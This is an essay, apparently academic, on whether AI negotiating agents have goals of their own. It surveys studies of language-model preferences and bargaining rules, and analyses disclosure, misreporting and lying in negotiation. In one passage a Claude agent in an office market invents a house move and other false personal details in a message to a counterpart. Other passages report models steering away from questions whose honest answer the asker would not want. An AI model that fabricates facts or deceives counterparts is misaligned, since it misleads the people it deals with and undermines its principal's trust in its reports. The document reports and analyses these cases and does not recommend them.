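There is a short argument that an AI negotiator can never have goals of its own:

1. Every goal that a negotiating agent has came from its principal, its designers or its training.
2. A goal that came from outside an agent is not the agent's own.
3. Therefore, no goal of a negotiating agent is its own.

One objection is that human goals have outside causes too, so if such causes disqualify a goal, nobody has goals of their own. A purchasing manager may care about punctual deliveries because her first boss shouted at her over a late one. Her wish for a comfortable income comes from her upbringing, and some of her other wants come from evolution.

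A defender could narrow the second premise to exclude only goals that somebody meant the agent to have. It would then allow goals that come from evolution, which has no intentions. But parents who start their daughter on the violin at four do mean her to love music. If she still practises every evening at thirty because she loves it, it would be strange to say that the goal is only her parents'. The narrower premise also excludes too little. A model can pick up verbal habits from its training text that no one intended, and the lack of intention alone is a poor reason to call those habits its own.

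The better reply is that people can revise their goals. The violinist can ask whether the hours are worth it, decide that they are not, and sell the instrument. A utility-function agent can't do anything similar with its weights. On this view, whether a goal is the agent's own depends on whether the agent could now give it up, and the goal's origin doesn't matter in itself.

Not every change counts as revision in this sense. If the utility-function agent has a rule that sets the weight on delivery to zero whenever the loading dock closes, the weight changes without anyone editing it, but the program is only following another rule that a designer wrote. A critic can argue that the violinist is similar, because she judges her practice by other things she cares about, such as money and her children, and she did not choose to care about those either.

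The violinist and the agent still differ in how much they can revise. She can also question her attitude to money and almost any other goal she has, though not all of them at once. The agent's rule affects one weight and cannot change itself. A language-model agent falls in between. It can list reasons against its instructions and refuse some of them, but developers train models to refuse certain requests, so a refusal may reflect one more goal from outside. Any change of mind also usually lasts only until the conversation ends, because the model's settings stay the same.

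Researchers who build negotiators often use "autonomy" in a less demanding sense. In *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues divide it into self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help), self-directedness (the freedom to act and the means to reach goals), and support for interdependence (the ability to work with others). An eBay "sniping" program, which bids at the last possible second, is self-sufficient but has little self-direction because it follows hard-coded rules. Entrants in the yearly negotiating competition have much more self-direction because they form beliefs about an opponent from partial information and decide how to respond, but their preferences are "often considered externally given."

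An agent can therefore be highly self-directed and still have no say in what it bargains for. Baarslag and colleagues mention the ability to generate one's own goals only in a footnote, as an alternative definition of autonomy. They mainly want agents to represent people faithfully, and an agent with its own goals could interfere with that. They want agents to question the principal during a negotiation whenever the answer would be useful enough to justify the interruption. If the loading dock closed, such an agent might ask whether fast delivery was still worth paying for and then change its weights. It would be revising its preferences only to match the manufacturer's.

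*Motivation and autonomy for pre-negotiation* (Munroe, 2005) describes agents that use built-in motivations to work out their preferences on each issue before bargaining starts. This is meant to help where a user cannot easily guide them. The agents generate negotiation goals only in a modest sense, because a designer provided the mechanisms that motivate them.

### Ping-pong balls and an invented house move

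Mikaela, an Anthropic employee who took part in Project Deal, told her agent that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which it called "exactly the kind of delightfully weird thing I'd want." The seller's agent, also a Claude model, replied that this felt "cosmically correct." Anthropic now keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf.

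The agent chose the ping-pong balls itself. Mikaela set a price limit but did not name an item, so something about the model and its situation led it to this listing rather than another. But giving the agent a present was Mikaela's idea. The agent's offer also repeated the seller's description of the balls as "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility", so the choice may owe as much to the advertisement's wording as to any taste for ping-pong balls. Claude can't play with them, and nobody has shown that owning them makes it better off.

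A single purchase also can't show that the preference would last. A tester could rerun the market twenty times with the listings in a different order and the balls advertised simply as "19 ping-pong balls, used". If the agent kept buying them, that would be evidence of a lasting preference. If it bought something different each time and explained every choice with equal delight, it would seem more likely that the model was playing a character who enjoys odd presents.

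The agent that blamed its late reply on moving house also invented a "conversation-starting chair situation" in its new home. An instruction to get a day with a dog doesn't require such details. So an agent can produce material that its principal did not supply, but that material need not express the agent's own preferences. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online, in which case the message is not evidence that the agent wanted a home.

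The message also doesn't show that the agent set out to deceive the dog's owner. That would require evidence that the model represented the truth and chose its words to hide it. The episode does show that the agent can write fluent first-person statements that have no basis in fact, so its remark about the kind of thing it would want is less credible. The purchase is better evidence than the remark, because the agent at least gave up $3 and the chance to buy something else.

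### Preferences without a principal

To look for a language model's own preferences, researchers usually ask it to choose between outcomes without giving it anyone to represent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They typically asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

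They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated the utility of an outcome $x$ as a random quantity with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$. To find how likely the model is to pick $x$ over $y$, they compared the gap between the two means with the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The probability that the model picks $x$ is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0, $10 has a mean of 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.32. Then $z$ is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the model picks the kayak about 84 percent of the time. If no set of means and variances reproduces a model's choices well, its preferences are not coherent.

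Larger models fitted this pattern better. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a preference cycle, but the largest models produced cycles less than 1 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which museum painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar across seven languages, different phrasings and labels, and prompts full of unrelated software logs.

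No developer would have chosen some of the preferences reported in "Utility Engineering." The paper estimates that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It concludes that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense."

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives with different answer options. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair of countries. In other experiments, five models changed their answers to opinion surveys when the order of the options was reversed, often by more than the typical difference between countries. Models that compared job applicants' cover letters also gave different ratings when they had to explain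 their reasoning first.

These results are compatible with the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*, which changed the wording but kept the forced choice. A model could have a slight but consistent leaning that shows up only when it must pick a side. Mazeika and colleagues can also reply that a model, like a person, may deny a preference when asked directly even though it appears across many choices. But GPT-4o's neutral answers make it hard to say that the model cares ten times as much about one life as about another. The test with a neutral option is arguably more relevant to a negotiator, which can usually propose a compromise or ask for more time.

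Sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that an agent has no preferences. Baarslag and colleagues note that people's preferences can reverse when the same outcome looks like a loss instead of a gain, and that negotiators often judge losses and gains against what the other side is getting. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in particular circumstances. Their neutral-option experiment also covered only one model. Their criticism is strongest against the practice of reporting the results of a single questionnaire as a model's values.

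### What models say and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show up in what they choose. By its own description, *Utility Engineering* mainly measures stated preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in the abstract with its decisions in detailed scenarios. However, those scenarios are imaginary, so a model that decides whether to divert a runaway trolley doesn't face the consequences.

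How well the two kinds of preference match also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, through abstract comparisons, and then ranked the same values from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences remained. For many models, allowing those answers in the dilemmas as well pushed the correlation to zero or below. These models gave so many neutral answers that little was left to rank, so the low correlations don't mean that they contradicted themselves.

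In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between completing a set number of items and completing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When the two kinds of task required the same length of output, most models chose fewer items more often for the tedious tasks, and the difference was larger in more capable models. A preference for writing less can't explain this, because it would apply equally to the creative tasks.

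In another experiment, models chose between questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The size of the effect implies that they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. An agent with this tendency might be slow to tell a manufacturer that its target price is unrealistic, although Wang and colleagues did not test negotiation.

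Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, because training that rewards helpfulness gives no obvious reason to dislike alphabetical sorting. If so, nobody assigned the preferences, but they still came from some kind of training. Without access to the models before their later training, the researchers could not tell which stage produced them. The choices may also be weak evidence of preference. Several models had a strong bias towards whichever option came first or second, which the researchers had to correct for. It is also unclear whether a model gives up anything by doing a dull task, as a human gives up an afternoon, so its choices may reveal less about its preferences than a human's would.

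If a model really wants an outcome, the prospect of getting it should make the model try harder. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They fitted utilities to each model's choices and could predict its choices on new pairs of outcomes 94 percent of the time. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome had been promised.

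The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is not distinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work. When the prompt stressed how important it was to do well, their entries won 76.8 percent of comparisons against entries written without that encouragement. Promised outcomes did have some effect, because the models' work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. So a manufacturer would probably get little extra effort by offering to donate to its agent's favourite cause, and more by telling the agent to try hard.

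This is strong evidence against treating a coherent ranking as a set of motives. It does not rule out every standing preference, since a preference could affect which task a model picks without affecting how well it writes. The aversion to tedious work could be such a preference.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to bargaining, because it uses games in which a model's choices affect how much money it and a partner receive. The researchers estimated each model's preferences from its answers to separate questions, then used them to predict its choices in the final round of each game. There were no later rounds to plan for, so planning ahead could not explain a failed prediction. The predictions differed from the models' choices most consistently on the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff, the size and direction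 of the error depended on the game and the model. A firm that asked a negotiating agent about money would therefore learn less than it hoped about how the agent would bargain.

A mismatch like this can come from mistaken beliefs rather than preferences. An agent that accepts slow delivery may not mind the delay, or it may have misread the delivery date. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separate the two explanations by asking a model for its beliefs, estimating its utility from its choices, and calculating how much of a loss comes from each. The models they studied fell short of maximising expected utility, so the estimated preferences are approximations.

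### Changing the instructions

All of these experiments measure a model's preferences under one set of instructions, or under none. Testing whether preferences persist requires changing the instructions and measuring again. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues did this with Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They had each model choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict from its activations how much it favoured each task. To test whether Gemma used this information, they added the probe's pattern to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1 percent to about 99 percent, depending on the strength and direction of the change. Representationalists ask for this kind of evidence that an internal state causes choice.

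The preferences were easy to change. When the prompt said "you adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose, and the model chose those tasks more often. When the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, its ranking of tasks correlated slightly negatively with its usual ranking. The probe had learned only from the model's usual behaviour, but it still predicted the evil character's choices better than the usual ranking did. Altering the same pattern also changed that character's choices. The model seems to reuse part of one mechanism for evaluating options, whatever character it is playing, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear evidence that all the characters shared a single set of preferences.

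This counts against the idea that the model has a fixed set of wants beneath every role. The implications for ordinary negotiation are less clear. The prompts about an evil character and about cheese both specify what the model should value. An instruction to buy cheap pallets doesn't cover tedious work or unwelcome truths, so it may leave the model's usual preferences about them in place. Models also don't always follow instructions about values. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its prompt, its choices in the dilemmas often moved further from that ranking, and Claude models' choices did so consistently.

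A tester could look for persistent preferences by having the same model negotiate for the manufacturer in some talks and for the supplier in others. Its preference about price should reverse. If in both roles it signs the first contract that beats walking away, and still does so after the tester rewrites the prompt, then closing quickly would be the model's own preference in the sense that it guides choices and survives a change of instructions. This would hold even if a quick deal does the model no good and the model can't give up the habit. The habit would also matter commercially, because a manufacturer and a supplier that both used this model would both have negotiators that settle too soon.

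## What "the best outcome for both parties" means as an objective

A manufacturer whose agent settles too soon could instead instruct it to find the best outcome for both parties. But this instruction doesn't specify how to weigh the buyer's gain against the supplier's, so even a perfectly obedient agent that sees both parties' gains could not tell which contract to sign. Economists have proposed several rules for weighing the two gains, and three of the best known lead to three different contracts.

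| Contract (buyer's gain, supplier's gain) | Total | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (90, 5) | 95 | 450 | 5 |
| B (75, 30) | **105** | 2,250 | 30 |
| C (55, 45) | 100 | **2,475** | 45 |
| D (48, 47) | 95 | 2,256 | **47** |
| E (40, 40) | 80 | 1,600 | 40 |

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the two gains and picks B. The product rule, from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), maximises the product of the two gains and picks C. The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller gain and picks D. A buyer's agent with a one-sided objective picks A if the supplier will sign it.

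Each rule has a sensible rationale. The utilitarian rule picks B over C because moving to C would take 20 points from the buyer and give the supplier only 15. But it ignores who gets the points, so it would rank a contract worth 104 and 2 above B. The egalitarian rule favors whichever party does worse, sometimes at a large loss to the other, as when going from C to D takes 7 points from the buyer to give the supplier 2. The product rule compares proportional changes. From B to C, the supplier's gain grows by a factor of 1.5 and the buyer's shrinks by a factor of 1.36, so the product rises. From C to D, the supplier's gain grows by a factor of only 1.04 while the buyer's shrinks by a factor of 1.15, so the product falls.

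Pareto efficiency isn't enough to choose between these rules, because it excludes only E. *An agent architecture for multi-attribute negotiation using incomplete preference information* (Jonker, Robu and Treur, 2007) describes agents that bargained over cars and reached deals on or close to the Pareto-efficient frontier, even though they revealed only some of their preferences. Contract A would also meet that standard.

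Researchers who want a stricter test have to choose a rule. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tests language-model agents as buyers and sellers. Its rule requires a deal to be efficient and the two sides' gains, each measured as a share of the total available, to have a product of at least 0.20. If the two sides waste nothing, a split of 72 to 28 just passes, though an egalitarian would still call it unfair. The agents reached agreement easily but often missed deals that were both efficient and fairly even.

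Sometimes the rules lead to the same outcome. In an example from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent values the first good at 2 points per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent has the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it values more, both get 200 points, compared with 150 each if they split both goods evenly. This is the best result whether outcomes are ranked by total, product or smaller gain. "The best outcome for both parties" has a clear meaning here because the agents' positions mirror each other, which is rarely true of a manufacturer and a small supplier.

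### How much the other side counts

Even an agent that adds up gains doesn't have to count them equally. Zhang, Lesser and Wagner, in *How Cooperative Should I Be?*, designed agents whose attitude to a counterpart can range from self-interested to fully cooperative, and beyond that to accommodating, where the counterpart's outcome counts for more than the agent's own. In its simplest form, a buyer's agent of this kind would maximise

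$$\text{buyer's gain} + k \times \text{supplier's gain}$$

where $k$ is the weight on the supplier. With the five contracts, the agent picks A if $k$ is below 0.6, B if it is between 0.6 and about 1.33, C if it is between 1.33 and 3.5, and D above that. An agent with $k = 0.5$ has a joint objective, but it chooses the same contract as an agent that doesn't care about the supplier at all. It would behave differently only with other contracts on offer.

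Zhang and colleagues argue that partial cooperation may be best even among agents that work for the same organisation. A fully cooperative agent would have to consider everyone's gains and every goal of the organisation, which requires more computation and communication than it can manage.

### Nash's argument for the product

Multiplying gains may look arbitrary, but Nash derived the rule from conditions that are easier to accept. He imagined two highly rational negotiators, equally skilled, who fully know each other's preferences. The deal they agree on should satisfy four conditions:

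- **Efficiency.** No other available deal is better for both.
- **Symmetry.** If the two sides' options are mirror images, they gain equally.
- **Scale.** Multiplying one side's points by a positive number doesn't change the deal.
- **Independence.** If they would choose a deal from a long list, they also choose it from a shorter list that still includes it.

Nash proved that only the product rule satisfies all four. The proof assumes that the parties can agree to a lottery between contracts. With lotteries, the largest product comes from choosing B with a one-in-eight chance and C otherwise. The average gains are then 57.5 and 43.125, and their product is about 2,480.

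The scale condition allows us to divide the buyer's points by 57.5 and the supplier's by 43.125, which makes the lottery worth 1 to each side. On this new scale, the two sides' gains add up to exactly 2 under B and C and to less under the other contracts, so no lottery among the contracts can give a total above 2. A longer list could contain every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less. Both sides would have the same options on that list, so symmetry and efficiency would require a gain of 1 each. The real list is shorter but still includes the lottery, which gives those gains, so by independence the parties choose it from the real list too.

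If the parties have to sign one of the five contracts outright, the proof doesn't strictly apply, and C is just the contract with the largest product.

Independence is the most controversial condition. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions leads to a different rule. As Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, their rule compares each party's gain with the most it could have gained. The buyer could gain at most 90 and the supplier at most 47. B gives the buyer 83 percent of its maximum and the supplier 64 percent, while C gives them 61 and 96 percent. The rule picks the option whose smaller percentage is largest, which is B, with 64 percent to C's 61.

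If A is removed from the list, the most the buyer can get drops to 75. B then gives the parties 100 and 64 percent and C gives them 73 and 96, so the rule switches from B to C, even though it would not have picked A. A buyer could defend counting A by arguing that it shows how much the buyer is giving up, and that a fair deal should reflect that. But the rule also gives a buyer who wants B a reason to keep A on the list, even if A has no chance of being chosen.

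### Comparing the two parties' points

The parties' preferences don't determine the size of a point. If the supplier had scored its contracts out of 200 instead of 100, its gains from contracts A to E would be 10, 60, 90, 94 and 80, but it would still want the same things.

C now has the largest total, at 145 compared with 135 for B, so an agent that maximises the total moves to C, which is better for the supplier. The smaller of the two parties' gains is now highest in B, at 60 compared with 55 in C, so an egalitarian agent moves from D to B, which is much better for the buyer. The product of the gains doubles for every contract, so the product rule still picks C.

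This is a strong argument for the product rule if one party's gains can't be meaningfully compared with another's. But people do make such comparisons. If late payment would put a small supplier out of business and early payment would mildly inconvenience the manufacturer, most people would say that the supplier has more at stake. The product rule doesn't account for this difference, so it selects C whether the supplier's 45 points represent staying in business or a trivial amount of money.

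Money is the obvious common scale, and it can also remove much of the disagreement between the rules. Nash noted that when money measures both parties' gains well and they can pay each other, they should sign the deal with the largest total and divide the profit equally. If each point were worth €100 to either party, they could sign B and have the buyer pay the supplier an extra €2,250. Each side would then gain 52.5 points, which keeps the total at 105 and makes both the product of the gains and the smaller gain larger than in any of the original five contracts.

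An agent can follow this advice only if it is authorized to make such a payment and knows what each contract is worth to both sides in euros. The method also assumes that €100 matters equally to the manufacturer and the supplier. The points were difficult to use because they required the same kind of comparison between the two sides.

### Asking the supplier for its points

In Nash's model, negotiators know each other's preferences, but the manufacturer's agent sees only the buyer's column. To maximise the total, it has to find out the supplier's points, most simply by asking.

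A supplier that reports double its real points moves the agent from B to C. The supplier's true gain rises from 30 to 45, while the buyer's falls from 75 to 55. The true total falls from 105 to 100, so the agent has followed its objective exactly and still got a worse result by that objective. A supplier that multiplies its points by four gets D. If the manufacturer also inflates its figures, the two sides can keep raising them until the numbers contain no information about what either side wants.

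Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents don't lie about how important a task is. This may be reasonable for two departments of one company, but much less so for a supplier whose income depends on its answers.

An agent could guard against simple exaggeration by rescaling the reports so that each party's best contract is worth 100. If it then chose the contract with the highest total, it would pick C whatever scale the supplier used. But rescaling doesn't stop subtler lies. If the supplier reports its gain from C as 40 instead of 45, D has both the highest rescaled total and the highest product. The agent then picks D, and the supplier's true gain rises from 45 to 47.

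A supplier can also lie about its alternatives. If it falsely claims that another customer has made it an offer worth 31 points, B looks worse for the supplier than walking away, so an agent that picks the acceptable contract with the highest total switches to C.

With the product rule, a party can also benefit from seeming willing to take risks. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a country that wants to join it bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1. The country prefers a high tariff and the Union a low one. If both are indifferent between a gamble and its average result, the rule sets the tariff at 0.5. If the country reports that it dislikes risk, so that its points are the square root of the tariff, the rule sets it at 0.33. The country therefore does better if it hides its caution, and the Union likewise does better if it hides its own.

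Lying by both sides doesn't always lead to a terrible outcome. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed two parties who divide goods by a bargaining rule and can each report false preferences. He called a division stable if neither party can gain by changing its report alone. For a class of rules that includes the product rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, he showed that the stable divisions include those a competitive market would produce if both parties had equal incomes and acted on their true preferences. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, found that these market divisions are also stable under a version of the utilitarian rule that puts everyone's points on a common range. So when both sides report strategically, the rule in the agent's objective may matter less than its designer expects. But these results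 are about dividing goods and don't show what would happen with five fixed contracts.

Honest information may not be enough for agents to find the best joint deal either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents information about their counterpart's preferences. The agents represented these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but their final deals depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on how much each side valued each issue. The experiment tested whether agents could use the information to their own advantage, not whether they could maximise the two sides' combined value. But it suggests that an agent told to find the best deal for both parties could know both sides' preferences and still settle near the first offer.

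### Two agents that both want the best for everyone

Suppose both parties have honest agents with joint objectives, and everyone can see the table. The buyer's agent maximises the total and proposes B. The supplier's agent is egalitarian and proposes D. The agents still have to bargain, because each regards its own proposal as the best outcome for both parties.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this normative disagreement, where agents have been trained separately on different principles for choosing among deals that benefit everyone. It can happen even if neither agent favours its own principal. If the two agents swapped rules, the buyer's agent would insist on D and the supplier's agent on B, so they would still disagree even though each would be trying to give the other side more.

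Stastny and colleagues tested the problem with simple learning agents. In one game, two agents repeatedly chose between two options. If both chose the first, one agent got 4 points and the other got 1. If both chose the second, each got 2, and if their choices differed, neither got anything. The first option has the larger total, and the second is more equal. If the agents choose between the options by tossing a coin that both can see, they average 3 and 1.5 points, which gives the largest product, 4.5. In another game, the agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and one benefited more than the other from the coins they could only collect together.

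Agents trained separately did slightly worse together than agents trained as a pair if they were trained on the same rule, and much worse if they were trained on different rules. In the coin game, an agent sometimes mistook the other's attempt to follow a fair rule for cheating and punished the other agent.

Language-model agents might do better, because they can explain their proposals and look for a compromise. C is an obvious candidate, as it ranks second both on total gain and on the gain of the party that gains less. But neither agent's objective requires it to accept C while it might still get its first choice. If each expects the other to give way, they can reach the deadline without a contract, which is worse than any of the five contracts under both agents' rules.

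### Settling on a rule beforehand

The parties could agree on a rule before their agents start to negotiate. If both parties told their agents to maximise the product, both agents would propose C.

Agreeing on a rule is difficult when it amounts to choosing a contract. Once the parties have seen the table, the buyer will prefer the utilitarian rule, which gives it 75 points, and the supplier will prefer the egalitarian rule, which gives it 47. They can agree more easily before they know which contracts will be available, for example when they expect to negotiate many orders and can't tell which rule will favour them each time. They would then have to keep to the rule even when one of them disliked the resulting contract. They would also need a way to check each other's reported gains and, for the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, a common scale for measuring them.

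Kıbrıs describes a game, devised by van Damme, which suggests that self-interested parties would settle on the product rule. Each party names a rule. If the rules conflict, the parties discard any deal that gives either of them more than its own rule did, then apply the rules again to the deals that remain, repeating this as necessary. For a large class of rules, the only stable outcome is that both parties name the product rule. But the parties must first agree to play this game, and they must know each other's gains.

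Stastny and colleagues tried giving each agent a set of acceptable rules instead. The agent starts with one rule from its set. If it notices that its counterpart is following a different rule and not cheating, it picks again at random from the set. In the repeated-choice game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. If the manufacturer's agent accepted the utilitarian and product rules, and the supplier's agent accepted the egalitarian and product rules, they could agree on C.

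A supplier can easily exploit this flexibility by giving its agent only the egalitarian rule. If the manufacturer's agent accepts both the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, the two agents will settle on D, and the manufacturer will gain 48 points instead of 75. If the manufacturer responds by allowing its own agent only the utilitarian rule, the agents again have no rule in common.

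## How the objective shapes what the agent discloses

A supplier would be quicker to insist on the egalitarian rule if it knew that the manufacturer's agent would accept it. Knowing the other side's limits and priorities is just as useful, so every negotiating agent has to decide how much to disclose. Its objective affects that decision, because information that helps two parties find a better contract can also help one of them take a larger share of its value.

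An agent can conceal its position from a counterpart by withholding, misleading or lying, and people judge these very differently. Suppose a buyer's agent would pay up to €11 per pallet and the cheapest rival quote is €10.80. If the supplier asks for the agent's limit and the agent declines to answer, it is withholding. If it writes "we've had several other quotes this month", hoping the supplier will assume they were low, it is misleading the supplier with a true statement. If it writes that a rival has offered €10, knowing this is false and intending the supplier to believe it, it is lying.

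### Priorities and limits

The effect of disclosure also depends on what the agent discloses. Suppose the manufacturer would pay up to €5,500 for 500 pallets delivered in ten days, and the supplier would accept as little as €5,000. Delivery in two days would be worth €300 more to the manufacturer and would cost the supplier €100 more. If neither side mentions delivery, they sign for ten days and share a gain of €500. If the manufacturer's agent says the manufacturer would like the pallets sooner, the two sides can switch to two days and share €700.

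If the agent instead discloses its reservation value of €5,500, the gain from the ten-day contract is still €500. The supplier now knows it can hold out for €5,490, so the disclosure mostly changes who gets the money.

Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum (2003), in *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation*, argue that agents should discuss the reasons behind their demands. In one example, two children fight over a banana. One wants to eat it, and the other wants the peel to make a teacher slip. Once they exchange reasons, they can reach a deal that neither had thought of. In another example, a car buyer who asks for a cheaper station wagon mentions that he has a big family. The seller replies that modern sedans are spacious enough, and the buyer agrees to look at them.

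The car buyer's disclosure may have helped him, but it also gave the seller a way to steer him. Rahwan and colleagues describe a travel agent who talks a customer into a different airline, perhaps because it pays her a higher commission. Priorities are also easy to exploit when a negotiating agent reveals how strong they are. A supplier that knows fast delivery is worth exactly €300 to the manufacturer can charge €290 for it. Saying only that delivery matters more than payment terms is safer, because the supplier learns where a trade might be possible but not how much it can charge.

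Disclosing a limit can also help the party that discloses it, because two parties that both hide their limits can fail to notice that a deal is possible.

### Sealed bids

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a model that shows how much two parties can lose this way. A buyer and a seller bargain over one item, which is worth $v$ to the buyer and costs the seller $c$. Each party knows only its own number, and both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer submits a bid and the seller an ask at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price midway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

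Two agents whose shared objective is to maximize their total gain can report their true numbers and trade whenever $v$ exceeds $c$. The price moves money between them without changing the total, so neither has a reason to misreport.

A one-sided buyer's agent has to balance two effects. If it raises its bid $b$ slightly, it will make a few more trades, each worth about $v - b$ to it. But it will also pay half of the increase on every trade that it would have made anyway. Suppose that the seller asks $2c/3 + 1/4$, so that asks are spread evenly from 1/4 upwards. The two effects balance when

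$$v - b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(b - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

which gives

$$b = \tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$$

If the buyer bids this way, the same reasoning shows that the seller's best ask is again $2c/3 + 1/4$, so neither agent can do better by changing its rule alone. Buyers with $v$ below 1/4 and sellers with $c$ above 3/4 never trade under these rules, so their exact bids don't matter. Other stable pairs of rules exist, but this one is the simplest.

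The bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value $v$ exceeds the seller's cost $c$ by at least 1/4. Suppose the item is worth 0.5 to the buyer and costs the seller 0.3. The buyer's agent bids about 0.42, the seller's agent asks 0.45, and they miss a trade worth 0.2. Across all possible values, one-sided agents miss about 44 percent of the worthwhile trades. These are the trades with the smallest gains, so missing them loses only about 16 percent of the total possible gains.

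Neither agent has lied, because a bid is an offer to buy at a price, not a claim about what the item is worth. A buyer that bids 0.42 withholds its limit without misstating it. If the rules had required each agent to declare its true value, giving the same number would have been a lie.

Whether a buyer who dislikes this waste should tell its agent to be honest depends on the seller. With $v = 0.6$ and $c = 0.3$, two honest agents trade at 0.45 and gain 0.15 each. But a one-sided seller that expects honest bids will ask $2c/3 + 1/3$, or about 0.53. This raises the price to about 0.57, so the honest buyer gains only about 0.03 and the seller gains about 0.27.

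The table gives the average gains over all values of $v$ and $c$, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Agents | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Honest buyer, seller that exploits honesty | 0.037 | 0.111 | 0.148 |
| Both one-sided | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |

Both parties would be better off if both had honest agents. But a seller who knows that the buyer's agent is honest gains a third more by exploiting it, and the buyer loses more than half of its gain. So a principal has reason to choose an honest agent only if it can count on the other side to choose one too.

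A buyer's agent that maximised the two sides' total gain could also lose its principal money. Suppose that $v$ is 0.5 and that the seller asks $2c/3 + 1/4$. To make every worthwhile trade, the agent would have to bid about 0.58, which is more than the item is worth to the buyer. If the seller's cost is 0.3, they trade at about 0.52, so the buyer loses 0.02 and the seller gains 0.22. One-sided agents would miss this trade. A manufacturer that gives its agent a joint objective would be wise to limit what it may pay.

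### Talk that commits nobody

In the sealed-bid model, the agents communicate only through binding numbers. Real negotiators also talk, and most of what they say is what economists call cheap talk. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2020 review, gives its three properties: sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff, the message does not commit the sender to any action, and nothing guarantees that it is true.

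Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a party with information who sends messages to a rational listener, who then makes a decision. The two want somewhat different decisions. The paper shows that the messages can convey less as the parties' interests move apart.

Suppose a supplier knows how many pallets a manufacturer's new packing line will use, which could be any number from 0 to 100 with equal probability. The manufacturer wants to order exactly that number, but the supplier wants it to order 10 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the order it wants. If the manufacturer believed the supplier's number, the supplier would add 10. If the manufacturer subtracted 10 to correct for this, the supplier would add 20, and so on, so no exact number is credible.

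A vague message can still be credible. Suppose the supplier says only whether the need is below 30, and the manufacturer orders 15 pallets if it is and 65 if it isn't. A supplier who knows the need is 20 would like an order of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully reports a low need. At a need of exactly 30, it would like an order of 40, which is 25 away from both, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Above 30, it prefers to report a high need. The supplier therefore has no reason to lie, but the manufacturer learns little.

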